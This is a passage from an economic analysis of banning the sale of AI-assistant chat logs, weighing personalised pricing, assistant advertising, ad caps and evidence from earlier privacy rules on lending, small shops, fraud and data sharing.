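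The 63% figure makes personalised pricing look better than it should because it uses a comparison price of $327, which the company never charged to everyone. ZipRecruiter raised its price to $249 soon after the first experiment and kept it there until at least 2021. The median personalised price was $277, so most firms would have paid more than they did in practice, and all would have paid more than the original $99. Compared with the $249 price, capped personalised prices lower consumer surplus by 11%.

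Dubé and Misra also simulated rules that stop the company from using some of the answers. Consumers did worse under every version of personalised pricing than under the best single price. In several cases, forbidding some of the data left them worse off than letting the company use all of it. A ban that covers only part of a log, such as health or location details, could therefore raise average prices even while protecting what people most want kept private.

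Firms had little reason to lie on ZipRecruiter's form, because a false answer would have brought them worse job applicants, and they didn't know the answers affected the price. Users of an assistant are in a similar position. But they may buy differently, since a small company filling a vacancy may shop quite differently from a person buying headphones. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, from Microeconomic Insights, summarises a study of ride-hailing, which comes closer to ordinary consumers. The study's model predicts that one form of personalised pricing would make 62.5% of riders better off but reduce consumer surplus by 2% to 3%, and would raise the platform's profit by about 8%.

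Nobody knows how common personalised pricing is, but a 2015 report by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers found few examples. Earlier studies suggest one reason is that demographic data adds little profit. Using it alone, Netflix could have raised its profit by only 0.8%. The other reason is that personalised pricing can anger customers, as it did at Amazon in 2000. ZipRecruiter's managers worried about this when they saw prices above $499. Chat logs could make personalised pricing more profitable, because they contain much more information about a person than age and postcode. They might also make customers angrier, if people found out that their chats were used to set prices.

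### Scoring a ban on this evidence

With the six headphone buyers, a ban that returns the shop to a single price leaves each assistant user $2 to $60 better off, depending on which of the three equally profitable prices the shop picks. Total surplus falls by $17 to $75 per buyer because fewer of them buy. Consumers also gain from a ban in the ZipRecruiter figures, but the effect on total surplus depends on whether personalised prices are capped. Compared with uncapped personalised prices, a ban is worth about $24 a month to the average potential customer and costs the company about $8, so total surplus rises by $16. With the $499 cap, consumers gain $2, the company loses $3 and total surplus falls by about $1.

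In both field-based studies, most buyers would do better with personalised prices than with the best single price, and a ban mainly protects people who would pay a lot. These are often richer people, but someone may also pay a lot for a medicine or a last-minute flight because they are desperate, and a chat log is likely to reveal their desperation.

Consumers who don't use assistants gain less from a ban. A shop could still read their conversations with its own chatbot and keep using what it learned from them about how keen buyers talk. The same is true of assistant users once their agents do the shopping. A ban helps assistant users most when they have told the assistant a lot but still do their own shopping.

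## Assistants paid for by advertising, with no log sold

A headphone maker can reach people like the consultant without their chat logs by paying the assistant company to show them an ad. The company can choose the audience using logs it already holds. A sale ban permits this because it is first-party use. Several of the largest assistant companies already make money this way.

### How an ad reaches a user

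According to OpenAI, an advertiser submits an ad and a bid. When a conversation touches on something the advertiser sells, OpenAI chooses an ad based on the topic, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone researching recipes, who might see an ad for meal kits. OpenAI labels the ad and shows it separately from the answer. The advertiser receives only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

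The headphone maker can therefore pay to reach frequent flyers without finding out who they are. But when the consultant clicks the ad, the company can infer that the consultant has probably been talking about headphones or travel. A shop that ran one ad for business travellers and another for students could send each group to a page with different prices. OpenAI says it will build guardrails against narrow targeting, which would make this harder, but it can change them.

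Advertisers may now also tell OpenAI what people bought, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) explains that in most campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or for results such as purchases, so the company has good reason to want these reports. It could know both what the consultant said about headphones and which pair they bought.

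### What the companies do and promise

OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 with American adults on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. The more expensive plans have no ads. By the end of August it had tens of thousands of advertisers and ads in more than 40 countries. It doesn't show ads to anyone it believes is under 18, or next to sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. The rule on sensitive topics is about where an ad appears, so by itself it doesn't stop a past chat about a lump from influencing the ad beside a recipe. Users can turn off the use of past chats to choose ads.

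In January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) never to sell users' data to advertisers and always to offer a way to avoid ads. It repeated in August, in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), that it would "never sell customer data". But eMarketer's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* calls a change to OpenAI's privacy policy a departure from the January promise. The new policy doesn't authorise sales, but it lets data move in more ways between OpenAI and its advertising partners. OpenAI also gives social networks and advertising platforms some identifiers, such as IP addresses and scrambled email addresses, to market its own products. The promise not to sell data still holds, but it doesn't mean that users' data stays with OpenAI.

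*Monetizing Intelligence* collects similar statements from other companies. Meta uses what people say to its AI features to personalise ads across its apps, so a chat about headphones can affect which ads someone sees on Instagram. Google chooses ads for AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results, based on both the question and the answer. Microsoft says that signals from whole conversations make ads in Copilot more relevant.

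Anthropic refuses ads and has campaigned on keeping Claude free of them. But the campaign doesn't bind the company to that policy, and OpenAI was once reluctant to run ads too, according to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*.

### What gets past the ban

A shop that bought the consultant's log could use it to push more expensive headphones. A shop that buys an ad can do much the same, because the assistant company picks out the consultant for it. Similarly, an insurer barred from buying the logs of people who ask about chest pain could still pay to have its cheapest policy shown to people who ask about marathon training. OpenAI's rule on health topics might prevent the insurer's ad, but a ban on selling logs would not.

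A sale ban works well against harms that depend on knowing who the user is. An employer can't use an ad to find out which applicant asked about depression, and a blackmailer can't use a count of clicks. A ban would also turn OpenAI's promise into a legal duty, which could bind a future owner if the ban included the successor clause that the Character.AI sale lacked.

### Selling a price instead of a record

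A company can go beyond choosing ads and set personalised prices on a seller's behalf. Amazon already lets brands offer discounts of 10% to 50% to groups such as repeat customers, big spenders and people who left something in their cart. *The Source of Data Value* uses this as its example of a platform that sells the use of its data. The platform can give the seller a tool for reaching an audience or make the offer itself, and neither requires it to hand over its records.

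In the model, a platform hosts two competing sellers and takes a share of their sales. It can also sell them a service that sets a price for each shopper. Sellers without the service charge everyone the same price. The paper compares three rules: the platform may not use shoppers' data for pricing, everyone who shops there must allow that use, or shoppers may refuse it and still buy anonymously.

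The table uses the paper's main numerical scenario, with one unit standing for $100. Each of the two products is worth $73 to a shopper whose taste it fits perfectly, and up to $100 less to one it suits badly. The platform takes a 15% commission, and a shopper loses $8 worth of privacy if a seller uses their data to set prices. The table's dollar figures are averages over all potential shoppers.

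| Rule on data | Share who buy | Consumer surplus | Platform's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use for pricing | 73% | $13.32 | $4.00 | $39.97 |
| Mandatory | 30% | $2.25 | $4.50 | $6.75 |
| Shopper's choice | 100% | $14.50 | $8.45 | $45.60 |

Without data, both sellers charge $36.50, and people in the middle don't buy because neither product suits them well. With mandatory data, people with a strong preference expect their favourite seller to charge them more for it, so they stay away. Only the middle 30% still shop, and they pay at most $30 because the sellers compete hard for them.

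The sellers again buy defensively. If one refused and only its rival had the service, no shoppers would come in this scenario. The platform can therefore charge the sellers everything they have left after commission. It gains 50 cents per shopper from an arrangement that destroys $33 of surplus. At a commission above about 17%, it would lose too much on sales and would drop the service.

When shoppers can choose, the middle 30% share their data and get the low prices. Everyone else buys anonymously at $38, which is $1.50 more than before.

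This favourable result for choice depends on the values assumed. Suppose the products are worth up to $90 and the privacy loss is only $5. By the paper's formulas, the anonymous price then rises from $45 to $75, and average consumer surplus falls from $20.25 to $14.50, although total surplus rises slightly.

Whether a sale ban would stop such a service depends on what the sellers learn. If the platform tells a seller which shoppers prefer the seller's product, a ban as defined here applies, because the platform is passing on information drawn from the log. If the platform sets the price itself and tells the seller only that somebody bought, a ban probably doesn't apply, even where shoppers have no choice.

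### Who can work around a ban

A ban on selling chat logs makes them more valuable to companies that can use them without selling them. Google, Meta and Microsoft already own advertising businesses. OpenAI built its own in about 200 days, with more than 50 technology and measurement partners, and can offer advertisers an audience of a billion users.

A startup with a million users can't run its own advertising business as Google does. It would probably use an outside advertising network, which works better with some information about the conversation. Sending the network that information in return for a share of the ad revenue could count as a sale, so a ban that doesn't affect Google's income might remove much of the startup's.

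The startup could still sell itself, because California and Maryland don't count a takeover as a sale of data. Taylor's two shops got the same result by merging as by trading a list. A ban could therefore encourage the large companies to buy small assistants, leaving users with fewer choices.

A ban on selling logs could also slow the large companies, because it would stop them from buying other firms' logs without buying the firms, as Google did with Spirit's customer data. None of the models estimates the size of either effect. A rule on what companies may do with a log, whoever holds it, would avoid favouring integrated firms. Utah's rule on ads in mental health chatbots is an example.

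### Why a cap on ads can help or hurt

A ban on selling chat logs would not cover ads, so a legislator might want to restrict those too, but ads help pay for the assistants' answers. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, for instance, would ban chatbot ads aimed at minors.

In *Monetizing Intelligence*, a single assistant company offers a menu of plans, each with its own quality, price and ad load. The ad load, α, runs from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. Prices can't be negative. Users differ in θ, how much they value quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user gets

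θ × q × (1 − δα) − price,

where q is the quality the company supplies and δ is the share of it that a full ad load spoils. Ads can spoil quality by swaying the answers, or by making users warier so that they tell the assistant less.

Quality costs the company q²/2, and ads bring in

λqα + r(α − α²/2).

The first term, λqα, means that ads earn more next to better answers, perhaps because a more capable assistant can better predict what the user wants to buy. The second term is what ads earn regardless of quality.

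With subscriptions alone, the company offers no service to the less keen half of its potential users, because a cheap plan for them would tempt keener users to switch down, and that would cost the company more than the plan earned. With ads, improving the cheap plan also brings in ad money, so people who would have had no service may get one.

The company also has reason to make its middle plans worse, because keen users are then less tempted to switch down and it can charge them more. In the paper's example, the same ad-free plan for the keenest user costs $75 if the company shows no ads to anyone, and about $83.50 if it can show as many as it likes on the other plans.

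The example sets δ at 0.9, λ at 0.5 and r at 0.18. Usable quality in the table is the quality left after the loss from ads, as a percentage of the highest quality the company could supply. The dollar figures are averages over all potential users. The paper reports consumer surplus for three of the four rows, and the other figures follow from its formulas.

| Cap on ad load | Usable quality, θ = 0.25 | Usable quality, θ = 0.7 | Consumer surplus | Company's profit |
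|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5% | 5% | $3.20 | $23.30 |
| 78% of the maximum | 7% | 15% | $4.90 | $18.80 |
| 25% of the maximum | 0% | 34% | $4.10 | $12.10 |
| Ads banned | 0% | 40% | $4.20 | $8.30 |

With no cap, ads ruin nine-tenths of what most users get. Under a cap of 78%, the company supplies slightly less quality to the user at 0.7, but ads ruin much less of it. The keenest users also gain, because the plans below theirs become a real alternative, so the company has to offer them a better deal.

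As the cap tightens further, each improvement in quality brings in less ad revenue, the company stops serving the least keen users, and consumer surplus falls. Close to a full ban, few of those users still have service to lose, while users in the middle keep gaining from cleaner answers, so consumer surplus rises slightly. The company's profit falls at every step.

A δ of 0.9 is extreme, though, because a labelled ad below an answer surely spoils much less than nine-tenths of the answer's quality. In the model, if a full ad load spoils less than half the quality and the company still offers an ad-free plan, slightly restricting an unlimited ad load always lowers consumer surplus.

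Nobody has measured δ for a real assistant. OpenAI reported in March that ads had no effect on consumer trust, but it chose the measures of trust itself. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which users trusted the AI less when a product of the kind they had asked for was labelled as an ad. It also cites a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation.

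### When the price is already zero

In the model of Dworczak and colleagues, a company that sells logs cuts its price, which compensates users for at least part of what they lose. A free assistant can't cut its price, and paying people to chat would attract bots. It can share the value of the data with users only through better answers, higher usage limits or fewer ads. If a ban removes that revenue, users lose some of these benefits instead of paying more.

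ChatGPT's free plan already includes a trade of this kind, since users can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

The cost function from *Monetizing Intelligence* gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a free assistant earns $50 from ads and $4 from selling logs for each unit of quality it supplies, it would supply a quality of 0.54. A sale ban would reduce that to 0.50, a fall of about 7%. Under this cost function, quality falls by the same percentage as income per unit of quality.

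A buyer might instead pay a flat fee for each account, however good the assistant is. The company would then have no reason to spend that money on better answers for the users it already has. A ban would hardly affect quality unless the company needed the fees to attract new users or to stay open. Real buyers would probably pay more for detailed logs, and people may well share more with a better assistant, so a ban would probably have some effect on quality.

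The company might also show more ads. ChatGPT had plenty of room to do so during its early ad test, when about 85% of eligible users could see ads but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, according to WrittenlyHub.

### How much money is at stake

OpenAI says it sells no user data, so a ban would cost it nothing directly. Its ad revenue gives some idea of what chats are worth to advertisers. On August 31, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though the $3 billion rate may be a seasonal peak.

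OpenAI's total revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Ads therefore supply about 4% to 6% of that revenue, or $2 to $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

That share may grow quickly. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected its total revenue to reach $70 billion a year by the end of 2026, and a company that is behind its targets has a reason to sell more ads. Digiday reports a goal of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, or about $100 for each current weekly user. *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (Axios, 2026) cites a forecast that AI search's share of American spending on search ads will grow from 0.7% to 13.6% in 2029.

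If ads in the world's most popular assistant earn $2 or $3 per user, selling logs as well probably wouldn't pay for much better answers. The bids for Character.AI, which came to less than $2 per adult account for the whole business, suggest the same. A full ban on ads would hurt free assistants much more than a ban on selling logs if OpenAI comes close to its advertising goal. Small companies that can't run their own ads are the most likely to depend on selling data, so a ban on selling logs could noticeably reduce the quality of their assistants.

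### The scores with ads in the picture

For users of an assistant that shows ads and sells no logs, a sale ban would have almost no effect on prices or quality. It would make them slightly better off once other harms are counted, because it would make the company's promise not to sell logs enforceable.

The ban's estimated effects are larger for the pricing service, but only if the ban's wording covers it. In the $73 scenario, a ban that replaced mandatory data use would leave the average consumer about $11 better off and raise total surplus by about $33 per person. A ban that replaced free choice would cost consumers $1.18 each and lower total surplus by $5.63. In the $90 scenario, where choice leads to higher prices, a ban that replaced free choice would leave consumers $5.75 better off each and lower total surplus by about 75 cents.

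Consumers who don't use an assistant neither gain nor lose as long as companies use chats only to choose ads. They could still lose if the ban led companies that also run shops and advertising businesses to take over small assistants, since those companies could use what they learn from chats to set prices for everyone.

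## Earlier limits on selling consumer data and what they did

No one seems to have studied yet what happens when a law stops companies from selling chat logs. Utah has such a ban, but it covers only mental health chatbots and took effect in May 2025. Economists have measured how older limits on other kinds of data affected borrowers, small shops and victims of fraud.

### Banks that had to ask first

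A 1999 federal law lets American banks sell or disclose customers' personal information to outside companies unless the customer opts out, and most customers never do. In 2002, three counties in the San Francisco area (Alameda, Contra Costa and San Mateo) adopted a stricter rule that would require a bank to get a customer's written permission before passing on the customer's information, even to companies in its own corporate family. The economists Jin-Hyuk Kim and Liad Wagman compared these counties with San Francisco and Marin, which had not adopted the rule.

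Their 2015 study used records of mortgage and refinancing applications. Lenders turned down a smaller share of applicants in the counties with the rule, a statistically significant difference, according to a survey that Wagman co-wrote with Acquisti and others. Lenders also seem to have started more foreclosures there during the crash of 2007 and 2008, though Acquisti and colleagues call that evidence only suggestive.

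In Kim and Wagman's explanation, a lender that can sell what it learns about applicants earns extra on each one, and competition forces it to pass this on through cheaper loans. Cheaper loans bring in less money to cover defaults, so the lender has more reason to screen applicants carefully. Illinois Tech's *The Tradeoffs of Consumer Privacy Protection* describes the reverse, in which lenders that face a stricter privacy rule raise their prices, screen less strictly, and end up lending to many high-risk borrowers.

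Suppose one applicant in 100 would default and cost the lender $20,000, less the fee already collected. A check that always catches this person saves an average of $190 per applicant if the fee is $1,000 and $186 if it is $1,400, so a $188 check is worth running only at the lower fee. Because the extra $400 reduces the value of the check by just $4, the income from data would change only close decisions in this example. The effect would be larger if lenders also compiled fuller files because they could sell them.

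In Kim and Wagman's model, allowing the sale of consumer data raises total welfare even though lenders reject more people. Their evidence from the Bay Area is weaker than it looks, because it isn't clear when the rule applied or to whom. The survey dates the rule from January 1, 2003, but a July 2003 Los Angeles Times article, *Parts of Laws Upheld That Limit Banks’ Sharing of Personal Data*, gives a starting date of September 1 in Contra Costa and San Mateo counties and Daly City. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had sued to block the rules. The judge let the counties require consent for sharing with outside companies, but not with a bank's own affiliates.

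Insurance Journal's *Calif. Judge Gives Split Decision on Local Privacy Ordinances* (2003) reports that enforcement was on hold for another 60 days. The Los Angeles Times lists San Francisco, one of the two comparison counties, among the places that had recently passed similar laws. In July 2004, a statewide consent rule replaced the local ones.

Rules in force for less than a year are unlikely to have caused foreclosures four years later, although banks may have changed their habits early. The crash also hit Contra Costa's new outer suburbs much harder than San Francisco or Marin, and would have done so even without a privacy rule.

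Little of this applies directly to chat logs, since an assistant company doesn't decide which users to turn down. But assistant companies may also learn more about people when they can resell the information. A bank can use the extra information itself to avoid bad loans. If an assistant asks about household income only because a shop will pay for the answer, the user loses nothing when it stops asking.

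### Lenders under newer privacy laws

California's general privacy law, which has let people opt out of the sale of their data since 2020, seems to have changed lending by fintechs, technology companies that lend online and rely heavily on applicants' data. *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending*, published in *Management Science*, finds that after the law took effect, fintechs' interest rates fell compared with other lenders' and varied more between borrowers. Fintechs turned down more applicants, fewer of their borrowers defaulted, and they made more mortgage loans overall.

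Sanchez del Villar (2023) compared counties on either side of the state border and reported, in slides about the study, that applications to fintechs rose by about 14%. Interest rates fell by about 0.08 percentage points, or roughly $320 a year on a $400,000 loan. The proposed explanation is that people share more with a lender when they can stop it from selling the information, which helps the lender tell good risks from bad.

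Acquisti and colleagues describe a study by Miller and Tucker of how different state privacy laws affected the use of genetic tests for cancer risk. Laws that restricted sharing results without the patient's consent encouraged testing, while laws that required informed consent discouraged it. This may be because a consent form reminds patients of the privacy risk, while a limit on sharing reduces it.

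Together these are the best evidence that a sale ban would make users more open with AI assistants. But they concern situations where people are likely to think about who will see their file. A user asking about a lump may think about that, but one choosing headphones usually won't.

Privacy laws also cost money to follow. Gupta, McGowan and Ongena (2023) estimated in *The cost of privacy* that complying with the same California law cost the average bank $880,000. Lenders passed the cost on, making the average prime mortgage $4,350 more expensive, and banks cut their lending by 3.4%. These findings are hard to reconcile with the fintech results, although one study examines banks' compliance costs and the other compares fintechs with their competitors. Much of the cost probably came from duties such as answering requests to see and delete data. A company that never sells its logs could comply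 with a sale ban at little cost.

A limit on data can also badly hurt a few people while hardly changing the average. Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied privacy rules that limited what data fintech lenders in India could mine. They estimate that the rules raised consumer surplus by 0.53% and cut lenders' profits by 15%. But people whom lenders rejected because of the rules were still 13.7 percentage points less likely to have any formal credit four years later.

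Some people without a credit history might likewise want a lender to see evidence of careful budgeting in their chat logs. They could still show it under a sale ban, provided they can send it themselves, but the lender couldn't buy everyone's logs to look for it.

### What Apple's prompt cost small shops

On April 26, 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before reading the identifier that lets companies track a person across other companies' apps and websites. By March 2022, only 17% of iPhone users had agreed (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023, *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*). An app could still use what it learned about its own users, so the policy resembled a sale ban more closely than the bank rules did.

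The change soon hurt online shops that advertised on Facebook and Instagram. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses data on shops' advertising and revenue. The hardest-hit ads were those that Meta, which owns both platforms, aimed at people likely to buy. The share of viewers who clicked on them fell by 37%. Shops moved some of their spending to Google, but those that had relied most on Meta still lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue, depending on the estimation method, compared with shops that had relied on it less.

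Small shops suffered most of the loss. Daniel McCarthy, who co-wrote the study, told the Smith Brain Trust (2024), a University of Maryland business school publication, that they couldn't move their marketing money to an equally effective channel and just absorbed the loss.

These figures compare one group of shops with another, so they don't show how much the economy lost. If someone who never saw a small brand's ad bought headphones from a larger rival, the rival's gain would widen the gap between the groups. Acquisti and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier European privacy directive. One study found that banner ads in Europe became over 65% less effective at changing what people said they intended to buy, but people may still have bought something other than what the banner advertised. The shift could still hurt shoppers in the long run if small shops close, and the evidence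 above of fewer businesses and higher prices after Apple's change suggests that some did.

The European study also found that the directive didn't affect ads that matched the content of the page. Ads in assistants are mostly of this kind, so a sale ban should harm them less than Apple's policy harmed Meta's ads.

Thousands of shops had built their businesses on Meta's tracking before Apple restricted it, but few if any now depend on buying chat logs. A ban today would close a market that barely exists, while a ban in ten years might hurt small shops as much as Apple's policy did.

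*Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* also raises the concern that privacy measures imposed by private companies can harm competition. A law would at least bind every assistant company equally, though it would burden companies with their own advertising businesses less.

### Fewer fraud complaints

Apple's policy also let researchers measure a harm unrelated to prices. Criminals use personal data to take over accounts, open new ones in other people's names and make their lies more convincing. If companies share less data, criminals should have less to buy or steal.

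The policy affected iPhones but not Android phones, so Bian and colleagues used phone location data to estimate the share of iPhones in each American zip code. They then tracked complaints to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After the change, a zip code whose iPhone share was 10 percentage points higher had about 6.1% fewer complaints than it would otherwise have had. Before the change, complaints had followed similar trends in zip codes with many and few iPhones.

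Areas with many iPhones differ from others in ways besides phone use, such as being richer on average, so Bian and colleagues looked for a case in which privacy protection got weaker. In 2017 Congress repealed rules that had not yet taken effect and would have required internet providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing sensitive information. Financial fraud then rose in areas whose providers collected more kinds of data and exchanged it with more outside companies.

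Other evidence is consistent with this. Complaints about identity theft and account takeovers fell after Apple's change, while complaints about mortgages and student loans barely moved. The fall was larger where local banks and internet providers had riskier data practices. Financial firms with popular apps had fewer data breaches. Bian and colleagues also searched 38 forums on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data, and found that discussion of Apple devices dropped sharply. On dark web marketplaces, the prices of financial data and data from phones rose, as they would if supply had shrunk.

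Bian and colleagues estimate the saving at roughly $274 million a year. That is around a dollar per adult, or about 2% of the $12.5 billion in fraud losses that Americans reported in 2024. The true saving could be larger because many victims never report their losses. It could also be smaller if criminals shifted to victims in places with fewer iPhones, because a comparison between zip codes would count that shift as a reduction in fraud.

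A chat log could be more useful to a fraudster than an advertising profile. It may contain the name of the user's bank, an argument with a landlord, a grandchild's first name and examples of how the user writes. Acquisti and colleagues mention that data brokers already sell lists of people with gambling or alcohol problems, and chat logs would make such lists easy to compile.

The size of the effect may not carry over to chat logs, though. Apple's policy changed the flow of data from a huge number of apps, while a few assistant companies selling to vetted buyers might leak less. A ban also wouldn't stop criminals from breaking into the assistant company itself, but it would prevent buyers from holding additional copies that could be stolen.

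### Many firms learning from the same data

The strongest argument that a ban destroys value comes from Jones and Tonetti, who published the final version of their model in 2020. It builds on the earlier point that any number of firms can use the same data at once. *Consumers should own their data*, their summary for general readers, gives the example of Tesla and Waymo, which both use data to train self-driving software. If each could also train on the other's data, both might make safer cars.

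The model compares rules about who controls the data. If firms own it, they hoard it, because a competitor could use it to replace them. If consumers own it, they weigh their privacy against what firms will pay, and they sell to many firms at once. This comes close to the best possible outcome. A ban on sales leads to the worst outcome, because each firm can then learn only from its own customers.

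The size of the loss depends mainly on how much a firm improves with more data and how much data others would have shared. In a simplified version of the model, several equally large firms each collect the same amount of data, and a firm's output rises by a fixed percentage each time it doubles the data it uses. The table shows how much more the firms would produce by sharing data than under a ban.

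| Firms in the market | Share of their data that others can use | Doubling the data adds 4% to output | Doubling the data adds 1% to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 30% | 7% |
| 100 | One-tenth | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | All | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | One-tenth | 2% | 0.5% |

If there are 100 firms, they do noticeably better than under a ban even when they keep nine-tenths of their data to themselves, because the first extra data helps most. The loss from a ban also grows with the number of firms that could have learned from one another.

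The market for assistants looks more like the bottom row. A handful of companies hold most of the conversations, and each already has a huge number and little wish to help the others train a better model. A ban on sales between them would do little harm because they would sell little anyway. The loss is more likely to fall on a startup, or on a company building a tutor or a legal assistant, which has few conversations of its own and could learn a lot from someone else's. The table rows with equal firms don't show this loss.

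Jones and Tonetti say in their slides that they deliberately left price discrimination out of the model. It therefore fits a company that buys chat logs to improve its product better than it fits a headphone shop that buys them to learn about the customer.

The difference also affects whether data is nonrival. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Two headphone brands can read the same log, but in the earlier two-brand example, a brand that knew buyers' tastes earned less than half as much once its rival knew them too.

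Jones and Tonetti also note that anonymous data can still be useful. A legislator could therefore narrow a ban by allowing companies to sell conversations for training once nobody can tell who took part. As explained earlier, though, conversations are hard to anonymize.

Evidence from health care suggests that limits on sharing data can cause harm. Acquisti and colleagues cite estimates that state laws restricting what hospitals may release about patients reduced the adoption of electronic medical records by more than 24%. Hospitals gain less from these systems if they can't exchange records with others. The researchers who made that estimate also estimated that a 10% increase in adoption would prevent 16 infant deaths for every 100,000 births.

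But privacy law didn't always slow the sharing of health records. Networks for exchanging them grew most in states that combined subsidies with strict rules on patient consent, and less in states that had only subsidies. Hospitals also need patients' records to treat them, and patients will usually agree to release them. Doctors rarely need a chat log for treatment, and a user who wants a doctor to read one can copy it into a message.

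### The scores on this evidence

A ban would probably help assistant users a little. They would face less fraud, and people with the most sensitive questions might ask them more openly. If the benefit were as large as that of Apple's policy, it would be about a dollar per adult a year in avoided fraud. That is small, but it is a measured benefit, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading a privacy policy.

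A ban would also benefit consumers as a whole, because fraudsters can also use what a log contains about the user's family and friends. But some shoppers might later pay more, or have fewer small shops to choose from, if purchased logs would otherwise have become an important way for those shops to find customers.

The ban's net effect on the combined welfare of consumers and firms is close to zero today. It could become negative if many small firms came to rely on bought conversations to build good products and the ban made no exception for fully anonymized ones.
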